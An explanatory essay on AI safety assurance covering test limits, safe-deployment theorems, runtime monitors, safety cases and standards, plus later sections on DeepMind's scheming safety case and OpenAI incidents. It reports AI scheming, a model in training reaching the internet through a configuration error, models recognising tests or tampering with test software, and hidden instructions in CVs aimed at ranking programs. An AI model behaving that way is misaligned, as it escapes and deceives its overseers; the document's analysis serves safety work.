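The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. Tests of this size can provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones, and catastrophic harms may well be rare. The harm rates are assumptions because developers publish few measurements.

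She overstates one part of the case for benchmarks. She argues that if the worrying rate is 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. But a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 questions, so even one harmful answer suggests a lower rate. Both results are evidence of safety, though the clean one is stronger.

Adding more test questions does not help with the other two conditions. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark questions resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The benchmark questions may still resemble real attacks, which also differ from ordinary requests, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. Without some assumption that links test inputs to real ones, a test that finds no harm cannot set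 an upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

A skilled red team can learn more from far fewer attempts. Suppose that its attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one complete campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, about the same reduction as after 4,400 clean answers when the worrying rate is 0.1%. If the attacks would also succeed against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. Developers therefore need to try the same attacks on models they know to be unsafe and models they know to be acceptable, but according to Kaur they hardly ever report results even for the unsafe ones. A failed campaign would be even less informative if the model recognised it as a test.

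### Failures, comparisons and bounds

Testers need much weaker assumptions to draw a conclusion from a failed test than from a passed one. A reproducible failure shows that the system can fail in that way, even if the testers chose an unusual input. A single failure in the ground test that nobody ran on Ariane 5 would have been enough to justify postponing the launch. Testers would still need a representative sample of inputs to estimate how often the failure will happen in use.

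Tests can also show which of two versions does better under the same conditions, although this can take more trials than people expect. Kaur calculates that developers need about 3,700 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 questions per version, the chance is 23%. The version that does better in the test may still do worse in use. Gringras found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between question formats, and that testers cannot predict the size of the difference from one format alone.

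An upper bound on the failure rate is valid for any number of independent trials, but only under the conditions those trials came from. If a harm may occur once in 10,000 answers, a developer with 520 clean answers can claim only that its rate on similar questions is below about one in 174, a limit more than fifty times higher than the possible rate.

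## Guarantees that do not require foreseeing the environment

Several theorems guarantee an agent's safety in an environment that its designers have not described. Instead, the designers give the agent something else to rely on there, such as a person it can ask or unlabelled data from its new surroundings. These theorems contradict one possible basis for the strong conclusion, the idea that nobody can guarantee safety in an environment without describing it.

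How much abstaining helps depends on whether the system has a safe fallback. A delivery vehicle that reaches ice its engineers left out of their environment model can usually brake and wait. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so if it flies into conditions its autopilot has not encountered before, the autopilot can safely abstain only if someone else can fly the aircraft.

### Pessimism with a mentor

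Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a possibly infinite list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a probability, which it updates as evidence arrives. To choose an action, it keeps the most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses and picks the policy for which this is highest. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it can ignore less of the total probability. The hypotheses it ignores have a combined probability of less than 0.5 when β = 0.5 and less than 0.001 when β = 0.999.

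The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human driver. It is more likely to defer when it expects the mentor to do much better, and it always defers if every available action has a worst-case value of zero.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as driving onto an icy road at full speed. Consider the "doomsday" hypothesis that the world behaves exactly as it really does until E happens, and never gives any reward afterwards. If the agent initially gives this hypothesis probability w, then

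P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w.

The mentor might still cause E, but the designers do not have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof works because the doomsday hypothesis and the truth make identical predictions until E happens, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The probability of the true hypothesis seldom falls far below its starting value, so the same holds for the doomsday hypothesis, which usually keeps a probability above 1 − β if β is high enough. The hypotheses that the agent ignores have a combined probability below 1 − β, so the doomsday hypothesis cannot be one of them. The worst-case value of causing E is therefore zero, and the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

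This can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and the designers want at most a 1% chance that the agent causes E, β must be at least 0.99999999. They can raise w by letting the mentor act for a long time first, because the agent then becomes more confident in the true hypothesis. However, this does not change the ratio of the agent's confidence in the doomsday hypothesis to its confidence in the true one. That ratio depends on E, so nobody can calculate it if nobody can describe E, and the designers cannot tell whether their β is high enough, even though they know that some β below 1 is.

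The theorem also permits E to happen while the mentor is in control. Suppose the vehicle is already sliding and every action will end in a collision. The agent defers to the mentor, the vehicle crashes, and the theorem still holds. To prevent this, the theorem has to apply to an earlier event, such as taking an action that makes a collision unavoidable. It applies to that event if a program could recognise such actions from the agent's record of observations and actions. That may be possible for visible ice, but not for ice that looks exactly like wet asphalt.

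The agent may also stop learning, because the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic vehicle will not be the first to try a safe new shortcut, because the shortcut might end in disaster. Unless the mentor takes the shortcut, the vehicle never learns that it is safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero over time, so eventually the mentor rarely gets a chance to try anything new either.

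The agent still does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and it can do better by choosing among actions that the mentor has shown it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives ½. The agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The largest drawback is the amount of computation required. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Designers can make this a mild assumption by including every environment that a computer could simulate, but no real machine could then update the probabilities of all those hypotheses.

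### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, removed the need to assign probabilities to whole worlds. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this chance. The product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its *regret* is how far that overall chance falls short of the mentor's.

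The agent needs to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that the right answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If two inputs are a distance D apart, using one input's answer for the other adds at most L × D to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant. For example, if the mentor brakes 25 metres before a junction on a wet road, the agent can do the same on a slightly wetter road with little extra risk.

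Their first result is negative. If the agent asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its regret can approach 1 as T grows, which means that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe although the mentor is certain not to. Suppose that wetness runs from 0 to 1, that L is 1, and that this range contains 10,000 equal intervals. In each interval, a coin toss has decided whether the vehicle should brake early or late. A wrong choice then adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and about half that on average. Over a million junctions, the vehicle asks 1,000 times, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 intervals and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

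(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 0.000013,

or one in 77,000, although no single mistake was very dangerous.

The second result is positive, and applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Both the regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help then approach zero. The agent mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks for help occasionally at random and whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown it for a similar input. It therefore makes few mistakes, and each does little harm because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation.

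But the agent may need the mentor for a very long time. Suppose n numbers describe each input. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the rate of asking in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). With n = 1, reducing the bound on regret tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds, and reducing the bound on asking tenfold takes a million times as many. With n = 10, these factors are 10²¹ and 10⁴². Because these are upper bounds, a particular agent may learn much faster, but nobody can use them to promise a date when the agent will no longer need the mentor.

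The algorithm may also need too much computing power. It keeps a score for every policy on a list of up to (41/ε)^d entries, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the policy class and ε is how closely the list must approximate that class. Even with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 10³⁶ entries.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A program can also use unlabelled inputs from deployment to decide when to abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that sort inputs into two classes. The designers have n labelled examples from the controlled environment and n unlabelled ones from deployment. The deployment examples may have nothing in common with the labelled ones, and an attacker who knows everything about the program may even have chosen them.

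Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a program h that gets every labelled example right.
2. Search for another program of the same kind that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on as many deployment examples as possible.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining examples, and stop when no such program disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of all the deployment examples.

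Suppose the vehicle's engineers trained h on images of dry and wet roads and then collected images of snow. One program that fits all the labelled images may classify snow as slippery and another may not, so Rejectron abstains on snow.

The guarantee holds because the rule that gives the correct answers is one of the programs the search considers, and it fits every labelled example. If h still made too many errors on the remaining deployment examples, the search would have found that rule, or a program that disagreed with h even more, and would not have stopped. The proof does not require knowing which program is correct.

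Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program's error rate in deployment is at most 2ε and it abstains on at most a share ε of inputs like those in the controlled environment, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 10, δ = 5% and a million examples of each kind, ε is 3.4%, so the error rate is at most 6.8%. Raising d to 1,000 raises this limit to 68%, and lowering the limit to 1% would then take about 7.5 billion examples of each kind.

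The error rate here is the share of *all* inputs that the program answers incorrectly. If the limit is 6.8% and the program answers only a tenth of inputs, up to 68% of its answers could be wrong. The theorem also does not limit how often the program abstains in deployment. The abstention rate can exceed ε by as much as the total variation distance between the two environments, so the program may abstain on every input in a completely new environment.

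The theorem also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it covers covariate shift but not a concept shift such as the change of tyres.

The method needs the deployment examples because some errors can be detected only by looking at many examples together. An attacker who finds one image that h gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the attack is detectable only from the unusual number of near-identical images. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method against this attack, using pictures of handwritten letters. It made few errors and abstained mostly on the attacker's images. A leading system that had learned to abstain without using deployment examples did well when the new examples were just capital letters, but failed on the attacker's repeated images.

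### Learning when to stop

Rejectron treats each input separately, but a vehicle's choice at one moment affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the method to whole trips. In its setting, the designers have recordings of what an expert driver saw and did in the controlled environment. They also have recordings from the deployment environment, but these show only what the expert saw, as in dashcam videos from another city.

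The vehicle follows one policy that matches every recorded action. Alongside it runs a small set of *validators*, which are other policies that also do. The vehicle stops as soon as any validator would act differently. For example, a policy that always brakes 15 metres before a junction may act the same on dry roads as one that brakes earlier when the road glitters. The two differ at an icy junction, so the vehicle stops instead of guessing which is right.

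Stopping too late is dangerous only if the vehicle has already departed from what the expert would do. To see why a small set of validators can prevent this, suppose that engineers draw 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection. On any trip, each of the 100 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the vehicle, so the challenger has at most a 1% chance of disagreeing before all the validators. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, implies that some random way of choosing validators keeps this chance at or below 1% for any challenger, including the expert's policy, which the engineers do not know.

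The theorem limits how often the vehicle stops in the controlled environment and how much more cost it incurs than the expert before it stops in deployment. Suppose the engineers consider 1,000 policies and have 2.9 million recorded trips from each environment. With 95% confidence, the vehicle stops on at most 0.7% of trips in the controlled environment, and its extra cost in deployment averages at most 2.8% of the worst possible cost of a trip. The required number of trips does not depend directly on their length. If each trip contained 1,000 decisions, applying Rejectron separately to each decision could take a million times as many trips.

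This first guarantee does not cover what happens after the vehicle stops. Goel and colleagues therefore consider a second arrangement, in which the expert takes over and finishes the trip. They limit how much worse the whole trip can be than one the expert drives from start to finish. If the vehicle hands over when a crash is already unavoidable, the crash counts against it, which closes the loophole in Cohen and Hutter's theorem.

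The second guarantee also covers policies that involve chance, but these need more data. To bring both the stopping rate and the extra cost down to ε, the number of labelled trips needed can grow as fast as 1/ε⁵, and no method of this type can do better than 1/ε³ in general. For an ε of 1%, these rates give 10 billion and one million trips, before multiplying by factors for the size of the policy class and the cost of a crash.

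In a small experiment, Goel and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft without wind and then added wind. They used 30 recorded flights from each condition and chose three validators by a faster method that the theorem does not cover. With a suitable threshold, the agent almost never handed over control without wind but often did so in wind.

### Correcting the error rate afterwards

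Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). They let the system make mistakes and use each one to adjust its caution. Suppose that the vehicle predicts a range for its stopping distance, and that the engineers want the true distance to fall outside that range in only a share α of stops. Before stop number t, the vehicle sets the width of its range by aiming for an error rate αₜ, based on past errors. Afterwards it applies the rule

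αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true distance and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small positive number. A miss therefore makes the next range wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower.

If αₜ falls below zero, the vehicle uses an infinitely wide range, which cannot miss. If αₜ rises above one, it uses an empty range, which is certain to miss. Either way, the next adjustment pushes αₜ back, so it never goes more than γ outside the interval from 0 to 1. Adding up all the adjustments shows that, after T stops, the actual error rate differs from α by at most

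(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of roads, in any weather, even if someone is trying to trick the vehicle. With α, α₁ and γ all equal to 0.01, the difference is at most 1 percentage point after 10,000 stops and 0.1 points after 100,000. The robot-arm gate that failed when its noise setting changed could not correct itself this way because its threshold was fixed.

But the guarantee does not apply to any single stop. If one stop in a hundred is on ice, the vehicle could underestimate the stopping distance on every icy stop and still meet a 1% target. It could also meet the target by predicting a useless infinite range for 99 stops and an empty range for the hundredth. The vehicle also has to learn the true stopping distance soon after each prediction, which is easy for braking but not for a forecast whose outcome takes years to appear.

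### What each guarantee needs

The five results need different things from the deployment environment, and these determine how useful they are when stopping is dangerous.

| Result | What must be available in deployment | Vehicle reaching unforeseen ice | Aircraft in unforeseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | A mentor who would not cause the event | Avoids driving onto visible ice, or lets the mentor decide | Works if the agent defers while the pilot can still recover |
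| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor who is almost always safe and answers at once | Asks if the road looks unfamiliar | Works if a pilot is always ready to answer |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Unlabelled examples, with unchanged correct answers | Abstains, after which the vehicle can brake | Abstains, but does not fly the aircraft |
| Goel and colleagues | Recordings of an expert there, and a safe way to stop or hand over | Brakes, or hands over to the driver | Limits the extra cost of the whole flight if the pilot takes over at once |
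| Gibbs and Candès | The correct answer after each prediction | Misses some icy stops, then widens its ranges | Limits frequent small errors, but not one fatal error |

Abstaining helps the vehicle only if it happens early enough. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 51 metres to stop, so a camera that detects ice 60 metres ahead leaves enough room. Abstaining does not help if the camera detects the ice only once the vehicle is on it.

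When an autopilot disconnects, safety depends on the pilots. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew had more than four minutes before impact. But they raised the nose until the wings lost lift and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its *Final Report* (2012) that the crew had no training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The autopilot's timely disconnection did not prevent the crash because the crew were not prepared to take over in those conditions.

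The results with a mentor or expert are all weak in that they measure the agent against that person. If the mentor is a pilot who would also have crashed, an agent that crashes may have no regret. Plaut and colleagues use an especially lenient comparison, with what the mentor would have done given the inputs the agent received, so an agent that flies into a storm is compared with a pilot who is already in the storm. They leave open whether an agent can learn to act almost optimally, while asking for help less and less often, when some of its actions have permanent effects.

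The theorems also assume that the mentor is available whenever the agent needs help. Even if the average rate of requests falls, a backlog can still form when many requests arrive at once, as happened with Waymo's vehicles.

### What the theorems refute

These results show that some guarantees about an agent are possible even in an environment that nobody has described. Cohen and Hutter's agent even learns from experience after deployment, which was one of Bieger and colleagues' main reasons for thinking such guarantees were impossible.

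Wang could reply that none of these agents is intelligent by his definition. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs practically unlimited computing power, whereas Wang assumes that resources are insufficient. Rejectron partly avoids this objection because it runs in a reasonable time if its designers have a training method that reliably finds the best-fitting program. But it declines some tasks, which an open system in Wang's sense cannot do. His reply therefore preserves the strong conclusion only for systems that must always answer. Not every application requires this, and a hospital would usually welcome a program that passes unfamiliar scans to a doctor.

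The weak conclusion still holds, because each of these guarantees depends on an assumption about deployment. These assumptions are often easier to check than a complete description of the world. For example, people can test a pilot in a simulator or confirm that stopping distances are being recorded. But nobody can test a mentor in conditions that nobody has foreseen, so the mentor takes on part of the designers' problem of foreseeing the environment.

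There is also little evidence yet that these methods work on large AI systems. Goldwasser and colleagues tested theirs on handwritten letters and Goel and colleagues on a simple simulated spacecraft, while the other two papers on mentors are essentially theoretical. Gibbs and Candès came closest to real use, testing theirs on data about stock prices and an American election, but their method corrected forecasts rather than controlling a machine.

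A competent mentor may be hardest to find for the most capable systems, because people would want to use them for tasks that no human can do safely. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

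## What follows for assurance

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a deployed system will be acceptably safe. It can be lost even if the system doesn't change. A guarantee that depends on a pilot being ready, or on friction staying above 0.3, is useful only while there is good reason to think the condition still holds. The people who deploy a system therefore have to write down its assumptions, monitor them in use, and decide in advance what to do when one fails.

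Experience in aviation suggests that most assurance effort should go into assumptions. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check its software properly against its safety requirements. Manufacturers achieve this record mostly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures to an earlier step, checking that the requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the possibility that a single sensor would fail. They fault Guaranteed Safe AI for covering only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering and omitting the ones that most often go wrong.

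Krentsel and colleagues call the continuing work on requirements and assumptions the *assurance–revision loop*. Developers revise a program until it passes its tests or proofs. Then, in an outer loop, people use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the environment model or the tests, and repeat the development work. In the delivery vehicle's guarantee, one assumption they could revise this way is that friction is at least 0.3 wherever the vehicle drives at 10 m/s.

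### Where the vehicle may drive

An *operational design domain* is the list of conditions under which a system is approved to operate. The engineers would like to specify "roads with friction of at least 0.3", but their vehicle has no sensor that measures the friction of the road ahead. They have to list conditions the vehicle can check, such as being on one of forty streets whose surfaces they have measured, an air temperature above 4°C, and no heavy rain. The vehicle can then use a map, a thermometer and a rain sensor to detect that it is leaving the domain.

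These conditions suggest good friction but don't guarantee it. If a restaurant spills cooking oil on one of the forty streets on a warm, dry day, the vehicle is inside its domain but the assumption of good friction is false. The domain is another model of the environment, so it can also omit things. The vehicle may also leave the domain without moving, because the temperature can drop during a delivery. The engineers therefore need to leave enough margin for the vehicle to get home or park before the roads freeze.

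The conditions are much harder to list when the system is a general-purpose AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the model's developer usually doesn't know which applications people will build with it, so the application developers have to describe the environment. But they may know little about how the model works.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A *runtime monitor* checks an assumption or a safety limit while the system is operating. Lui Sha described a common way to use one in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complicated controller runs the machine most of the time. If the monitor detects trouble, a simple, thoroughly checked controller takes over. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still return the machine to a safe state.

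Such a monitor can protect a system without modelling how it works. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without a detailed picture of its core. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitors for components that use machine learning, because nobody can yet explain in detail how these components work, and because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

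The delivery vehicle can check friction by braking. If it slows by 2.9 m/s every second without sliding, friction is at least 0.3. It could run this test at the start of each street, although braking that hard may spill any liquids it is carrying. If the tyres slide, it falls back to the 6 m/s limit that the engineers calculated for a friction of 0.1.

A friction test covers only the stretch of road where the vehicle performs it. If the vehicle passes the test and then meets ice halfway down the street, slowing from 10 to 6 m/s at a friction coefficient of 0.1 takes 33 metres, and the safety guarantee does not hold over that distance. Engineers can make the vehicle test more often or drive more slowly in cold weather, but a monitor that detects ice by sliding on it will always detect it a little late.

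A monitor can also miss what its designers overlooked. Krentsel and colleagues propose that AI agents write a monitor for every important assumption that people can observe. They warn that monitors based on the original requirements and environment model may have the same omissions, so they want operators to review the monitors and add independent measurements. Even a well-chosen monitor may miss small changes for a long time, as the experiments with the digital assistant showed.

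Safety plans often rely on a person to take over when an automated system fails. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, notes that human supervisors of such systems are often ineffective. They come to depend on the automation, misunderstand what mode it is in, grow tired of alarms and lose skills they no longer practise. According to the report, these problems are manageable, but only if designers study how they arise in each kind of system. A plan that relies on a person therefore assumes that the person will be able to take over, and somebody has to check that assumption too.

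### Releasing in stages

A staged release exposes more people to the system only as the evidence for its safety grows. In the typical sequence Krentsel and colleagues describe, developers replay recorded situations, run the new version on live data without letting it act, release it to a small group, and finally extend it to everyone. At each stage, developers need a condition for stopping and a tested way to *roll back*, or return to the previous version.

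To test the friction assumption, the engineers could first calculate what speeds the vehicle would have chosen on last winter's recorded trips. Next, a person could drive it through January while the software only logged its choices and the measured friction. Three vehicles could then drive themselves on ten streets. If friction fell below 0.3 anywhere the vehicles were allowed to drive at 10 m/s, the engineers would stop the trial and return the fleet to a limit of 6 m/s.

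Small deployment stages reduce the harm from a bad assumption, but they also reduce what engineers can learn. If three vehicles each make 100 stops a day for 30 days without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 failure per 3,000 stops. At that rate, a fleet of 200 vehicles making 20,000 stops a day could still have nearly seven failures a day.

Skipping staged release can do far more harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It later promised to release such updates in stages. Many of the computers had to be repaired by hand because they crashed before they could receive a corrected file. Even when a rollback works, it restores only the old software and does not undo harm already done, such as the leak of a confidential document or an injury to a pedestrian.

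### A safety case that can expire

The engineers now have a domain, a monitor and a release plan, and they need to record why these should be enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a strict method for writing one.

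Assurance 2.0 builds a case from claims, arguments and evidence. Each step of the argument should normally be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. For example, "the vehicle stops within 20 metres on these streets" follows from "friction is at least 0.3 on these streets" and "the vehicle stops within 20 metres at that friction". Anyone who doubts a claim can record the doubt as a *defeater*, such as "the engineers took all their measurements in July". The people building the case must refute every defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

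The method also separates what people measured from what they want to conclude. The engineers measured friction of at least 0.3 at 400 points in July, and they want to conclude that it is at least 0.3 whenever the vehicle drives there. Reviewers ask whether the evidence would be less likely if the conclusion were false. The July readings would be the same whether or not the streets freeze in January, so they are no evidence about January.

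The case is finished when nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict. This standard is demanding, but it can't catch a possibility that no reviewer has thought of. The case therefore also needs to specify what would show that it was wrong. Krentsel and colleagues want each version to list its assumptions, the evidence for them, the approved scope, the people responsible and the conditions that would invalidate it. An entry for friction might look like this.

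| Part of the entry | Friction assumption |
|---|---|
| Claim it supports | From 10 m/s, the vehicle stops within 20 m. |
| Evidence | Friction measured on all forty streets, in summer and winter |
| Approved scope | Those streets, above 4°C, without heavy rain |
| Person responsible | The fleet's safety engineer |
| Monitor | A brake test at the start of each street |
| Planned response | Limit the vehicle to 6 m/s and inform the safety engineer the same day |
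| What would invalidate it | A reading below 0.3 inside the scope, new tyres, resurfacing, a larger fleet, or any stop longer than predicted |

The last condition, a stop longer than predicted, is the most useful because it doesn't depend on a particular cause. It would reveal spilled oil, worn brakes or a problem nobody has thought of, provided the stop happened where there was nothing to hit.

Suppose that on a dry day in May, a brake test near a busy junction measures a friction of 0.2. The vehicle slows down, and the engineers save its records so they can reproduce what happened. They find that the fleet has polished the asphalt. The software worked as designed, but the environment model had left out wear. Resurfacing that one junction would not prevent the same problem at others, so the engineers correct the model. They now assume a friction of 0.15 at busy junctions and lower the speed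 limit there to 7.5 m/s, from which the vehicle can stop in 19 metres. Three vehicles try the new limit before the rest of the fleet.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

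| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Braking from 10 m/s on damp asphalt | Braking from 10 m/s on ice |
| Unknown | A street covered in confetti, which turns out to be harmless | A dry junction that the fleet has polished |

Developers are supposed to make known hazardous scenarios safe enough by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving in varied traffic, so they can address those too. The standard allows for some remaining undiscovered, but calls for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low. That argument is hard to make because nobody can list the undiscovered scenarios or work out how much harm they would do.

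UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, gives the safety case a larger role after release. Its principal author was Phil Koopman, who warned about risk hot-spots. The standard requires developers to monitor *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims in the case. If one claim is that the vehicle brakes late at most once in a million stops, and the fleet's records show three times in a million, that claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. Developers must also investigate incidents and near misses and update the case. The standard doesn't fix an acceptable accident rate, so a company could follow it carefully and still set a poor target.

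The European Union's AI Act (2024) limits what developers must look for in advance to what is "reasonably foreseeable". Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using it as intended. The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as unintended use that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition doesn't explain what makes something reasonably foreseeable, so regulators and courts will have to decide what a provider should have foreseen.

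This duty mostly does not cover unawareness. Some applicants hide instructions to the ranking program in white text on their CVs. A provider today could foresee that, but one that released its program before anybody had thought of the trick could not. The Act partly covers such cases by requiring providers to collect data after release and evaluate any other risks the data reveal. This helps later applicants more than the first ones. Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If many employers' programs reject the same people, each provider may be able to do little about the combined effect.

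### Google DeepMind's safety case

Safety cases for the most capable AI models are recent, and few outsiders have examined one in detail. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have these abilities.

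*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-invented Assurance 2.0, so the review isn't an independent test of the method, though its findings about the safety case can be judged separately.

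The reviewers could not tell exactly where the model was supposed to be safe, so the safety case in effect had no operational design domain. It covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. It also did not say whether "the model" included tools, memory and other software around it.

The tests of situational awareness provided less evidence than it seemed, because nine of the eleven were versions of one task. In that task, the model had to notice that it could not finish without changing a configuration file. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model fails this type of test, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks situational awareness in deployment.

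The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. Neither CrowdStrike's update nor the faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital involved any. Knight's software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost the firm over $460 million. That example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe harm. The CrowdStrike update shows that an ordinary mistake can do enormous damage if it reaches enough computers, but it didn't involve scheming, which was the real subject of the safety case.

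The reviewers' broadest objection is that tests of a product cannot justify deploying it when failure could be severe. They describe four ways in which a case built only on such tests can fail:

- *Uncontrolled changes.* Developers keep updating their models, and tests of one version are not evidence about the next unless somebody controls the changes and repeats the tests.
- *Unreliable test equipment.* The testing software may contain faults, and a model that works inside the company might be able to tamper with it.
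- *Weak governance.* Commercial pressure can erode oversight after the tests, unless somebody has the authority to stop a deployment.
- *Poor safety culture or skills.* Good tests depend on competent people who report problems freely. DeepMind's own authors called some of their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

In each of these, the tests may have been accurate when they were run, but the conclusion may be wrong later or elsewhere. However, the review shows only that the published case left these matters out, not that DeepMind neglected them. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not establish whether the case had supported any decision to deploy the model or was just a research exercise. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its weak points.

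Barrett and colleagues also asked how long a safety case should last. Gemini's documentation was based on the assumption that if one model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would too. But developers normally try to improve their models' ability to plan and to understand their situation, and enough improvement would make the safety case false. Barrett and colleagues therefore want every safety case to specify when it expires and which changes would end it sooner.

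### OpenAI and the assumption of isolation

OpenAI has repeatedly had to revise its assumption that a model in training or testing cannot reach the internet. That assumption proved false in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the company isolated its systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Automated investigators examine suspicious activity, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

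This is a monitor with a planned response, and the default is to stop. It may be too slow, though, because an hour can pass between the first concern and the pause, and Knight Capital's losses built up in 45 minutes.

The assumption failed again on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training gained limited internet access by using a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control shortens the last step of the response, but someone or something still has to notice the problem and give the command.

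OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding some results over others. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

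The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that contain several parts of the outer loop. Under them, developers should use their own partly trained models to attack the sandbox and find its gaps, which treats isolation as something to test. They should keep records that nobody, including the model, can alter. They should track how often models recognise a test and set a level at which this blocks further progress. A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. However, the guidelines cover only this type of training, not deployment.

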